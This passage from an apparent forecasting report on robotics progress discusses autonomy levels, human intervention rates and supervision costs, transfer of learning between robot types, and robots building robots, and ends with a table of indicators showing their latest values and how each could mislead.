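*Robotics Levels of Autonomy* takes a different approach and ranks abilities by what customers will pay for. Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Robotics Levels of Autonomy*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, distinguish five levels:

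| Level | What the robot can do | Commercial use in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Repeat a scripted motion | Standard in car and electronics factories |
| 1 | Recognise varied items, pick them up and sort them | In use in parcel centres and spreading to other warehouses |
| 2 | Find its way through unfamiliar places | Early production, mostly inspecting industrial sites |
| 3 | Do basic low-skill manual tasks | Early pilots in kitchens, laundries and factories |
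| 4 | Do delicate tasks that depend on force, such as starting a screw on the right thread | Research only |

These levels rate kinds of ability, whereas Epoch AI's five stages rate individual tasks. Because the scale emphasizes commercial use, it is hard to raise a rating with a video alone. Physical Intelligence released its key and peanut butter videos a few months after the scale was published, but an average success rate of 52% would not move Level 4 out of the research stage.

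The levels can also mislead by suggesting that robots advance through a single sequence. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that a robot may aim at one level and still benefit from work on others. They also call robots that can do any task in any domain an inevitability, but nothing in the scale supports that. Reaching Level 3 in laundries would be good evidence for claim B in laundries, but it would not show that Level 4 must follow. The scale also provides almost no evidence about claim A, since a company could reach any level by training separately for each job.

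### How often does someone have to help?

Knuhtsen and colleagues also use figures to explain why early picking robots disappointed their buyers. In 2015, researchers collected 700 hours of grasping attempts and got a robot to succeed 80% of the time. At that success rate, about 40% of failures needed a person, who took around six minutes to restart the line.

Suppose such a robot attempts a pick every six seconds, or 600 an hour. With an 80% success rate, it would call for help 48 times per hour of picking, stopping the line for almost five hours. At 99%, it would call 2.4 times and stop the line for about 14 minutes. At 99.99%, it would call about once every 42 hours. A buyer comparing 99% with 99.99% would be unlikely to realize that the first robot needs constant attention while the second can work all week.

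Time between interventions expresses this difference directly. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, calls the human intervention rate the key metric for self-driving cars because it will determine whether they make money. He was writing only about cars, but the reasoning carries over to other robots. If $T$ is the average time between requests for help and $m$ is the time each request takes, one person can look after at most

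$$N=\frac{T}{m}$$

robots. If a robot needs three minutes of help every two hours, one person can serve up to 40 robots, and a wage of $30 an hour adds $0.75 to the hourly cost of each. If it needs the same help every ten minutes, the limit is about three robots, and supervision costs $9 an hour for each. For comparison, Knuhtsen and colleagues report that factories with scripted robots typically have one technician for every 12 to 20 machines.

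These limits assume that requests arrive evenly. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars all needed help at the same time, and people were stuck behind them. An average doesn't show such a surge, so a company should also report figures for its worst hour.

Intervention rates are also easy to lower without improving the robot. A company can give the robot easier work, let it fail without anyone stepping in, or not count the times a remote worker confirms the robot's choice. Comparing rates would require a common definition of intervention, such as any time a person sends the robot information or touches its work.

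### Does progress spread from one kind of robot to another?

Coefficient Giving asks how much progress in one field of robotics helps the others, if self-driving cars, military drones, industrial robots and humanoids are separate fields. This open question affects how to read all the indicators in this section. The grant-maker also asks whether the large models that control robots will be general or specific to one task or body.

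A milestone with one kind of robot is some evidence about the others if progress carries over easily between them, and a forecaster can then combine results from arms and humanoids. Otherwise, a forecaster interested in factories should ignore driverless taxis. Little progress seems to have carried over from cars to manipulation, since Waymo's success did not noticeably help robots pick things up. There is better evidence that progress carries over between robots that do similar work. For example, π0.7 folded shirts with heavy industrial arms after learning on light ones.

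Researchers could measure how well learning transfers between types of robot by how much training it saves. If a humanoid needs 1,000 demonstrations to learn to load a shelf, but only 400 when its model has already trained on data from robot arms, the arm data has cut the demonstrations needed by 60%. They could repeat this for each pair of robot types in both directions, since arm data might help humanoids more than humanoid data helps arms.

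General-purpose models make it harder to measure whether progress on one type of robot spreads to another. GPT-6.2 Astra improved on real arms and also did well with a simulated humanoid, but both results may come from the same improvement in the model. Which explanation is right may not matter for predicting how soon a new type of robot will become useful, but it matters a great deal for deciding what to fund. If the model's improvement explains both results, money spent on arm data would do little for humanoids.

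### Robots that build robots

The most direct indicator of the industrial growth that Davidson and Hadshar describe is the share of robot-making work that robots do. This share is already high in some places. Knuhtsen and colleagues quote a representative of the Japanese manufacturer FANUC as saying that its robots build a new robot every 80 seconds in one factory. If that factory ran nonstop, it would produce about 394,000 robots a year, nearly 70% of the robotic arms that Epoch AI counted worldwide in 2025, so it presumably doesn't keep up that pace all year. These robots are at Level 0, repeating scripted motions in a building designed around them. People still make many of the parts, mine the metal and build the factory.

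The automated share of the work of building robots is also a misleading measure, because a rise from 90% to 99% looks small but cuts the human work per robot tenfold. Human hours per robot, including the labor of mining the raw materials and every later step, would show that change much more clearly.

The table below compares this indicator with seven others. The indicator in the last row doesn't involve robots, because claim C, that transformative AI is nearer, may depend more on automated research than on robot manipulation.

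| Indicator | Claims it informs | Latest value | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on unseen tasks without fine-tuning | A, if the developer discloses the training data; B to some extent | 74.8% on RoboLab's 120 simulated tasks, by an agent running GPT-6 Astra (October 2026) | The tasks may resemble training data, and real robots may do worse |
| Success at familiar chores in unfamiliar homes | B | 56% in 30 homes, by Figure's own count (September 2026) | The company chooses the chores and the homes |
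| Hours between interventions | B | At least 24 for DYNA's napkin-folding robot; no comparable figures across companies | Easy work and narrow definitions of help raise the number |
| Cost per completed task | B; C if the task is part of making robots | About $115 on the hardest tasks of one benchmark with real robots (November 2026) | It may leave out installation, supervision and damage |
| Length of task | B; A if the task needs planning | Up to 10 minutes after one demonstration, with people helping after failures (August 2026) | Repeating an easy motion can make a task long |
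| Training saved by data from another kind of robot | A, mostly within robotics; C if it makes industrial robots cheaper to train | No general figure; π0.7 folded shirts on new arms in 80% of attempts without new demonstrations | The two robots may be very similar |
| Human hours per robot built | C, for self-expanding industry | No published figure | Counting only final assembly hides work on parts and factories |
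| Speed-up of AI research | C; A to some extent | Progress at Anthropic about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 (METR's estimate) | Nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without AI |
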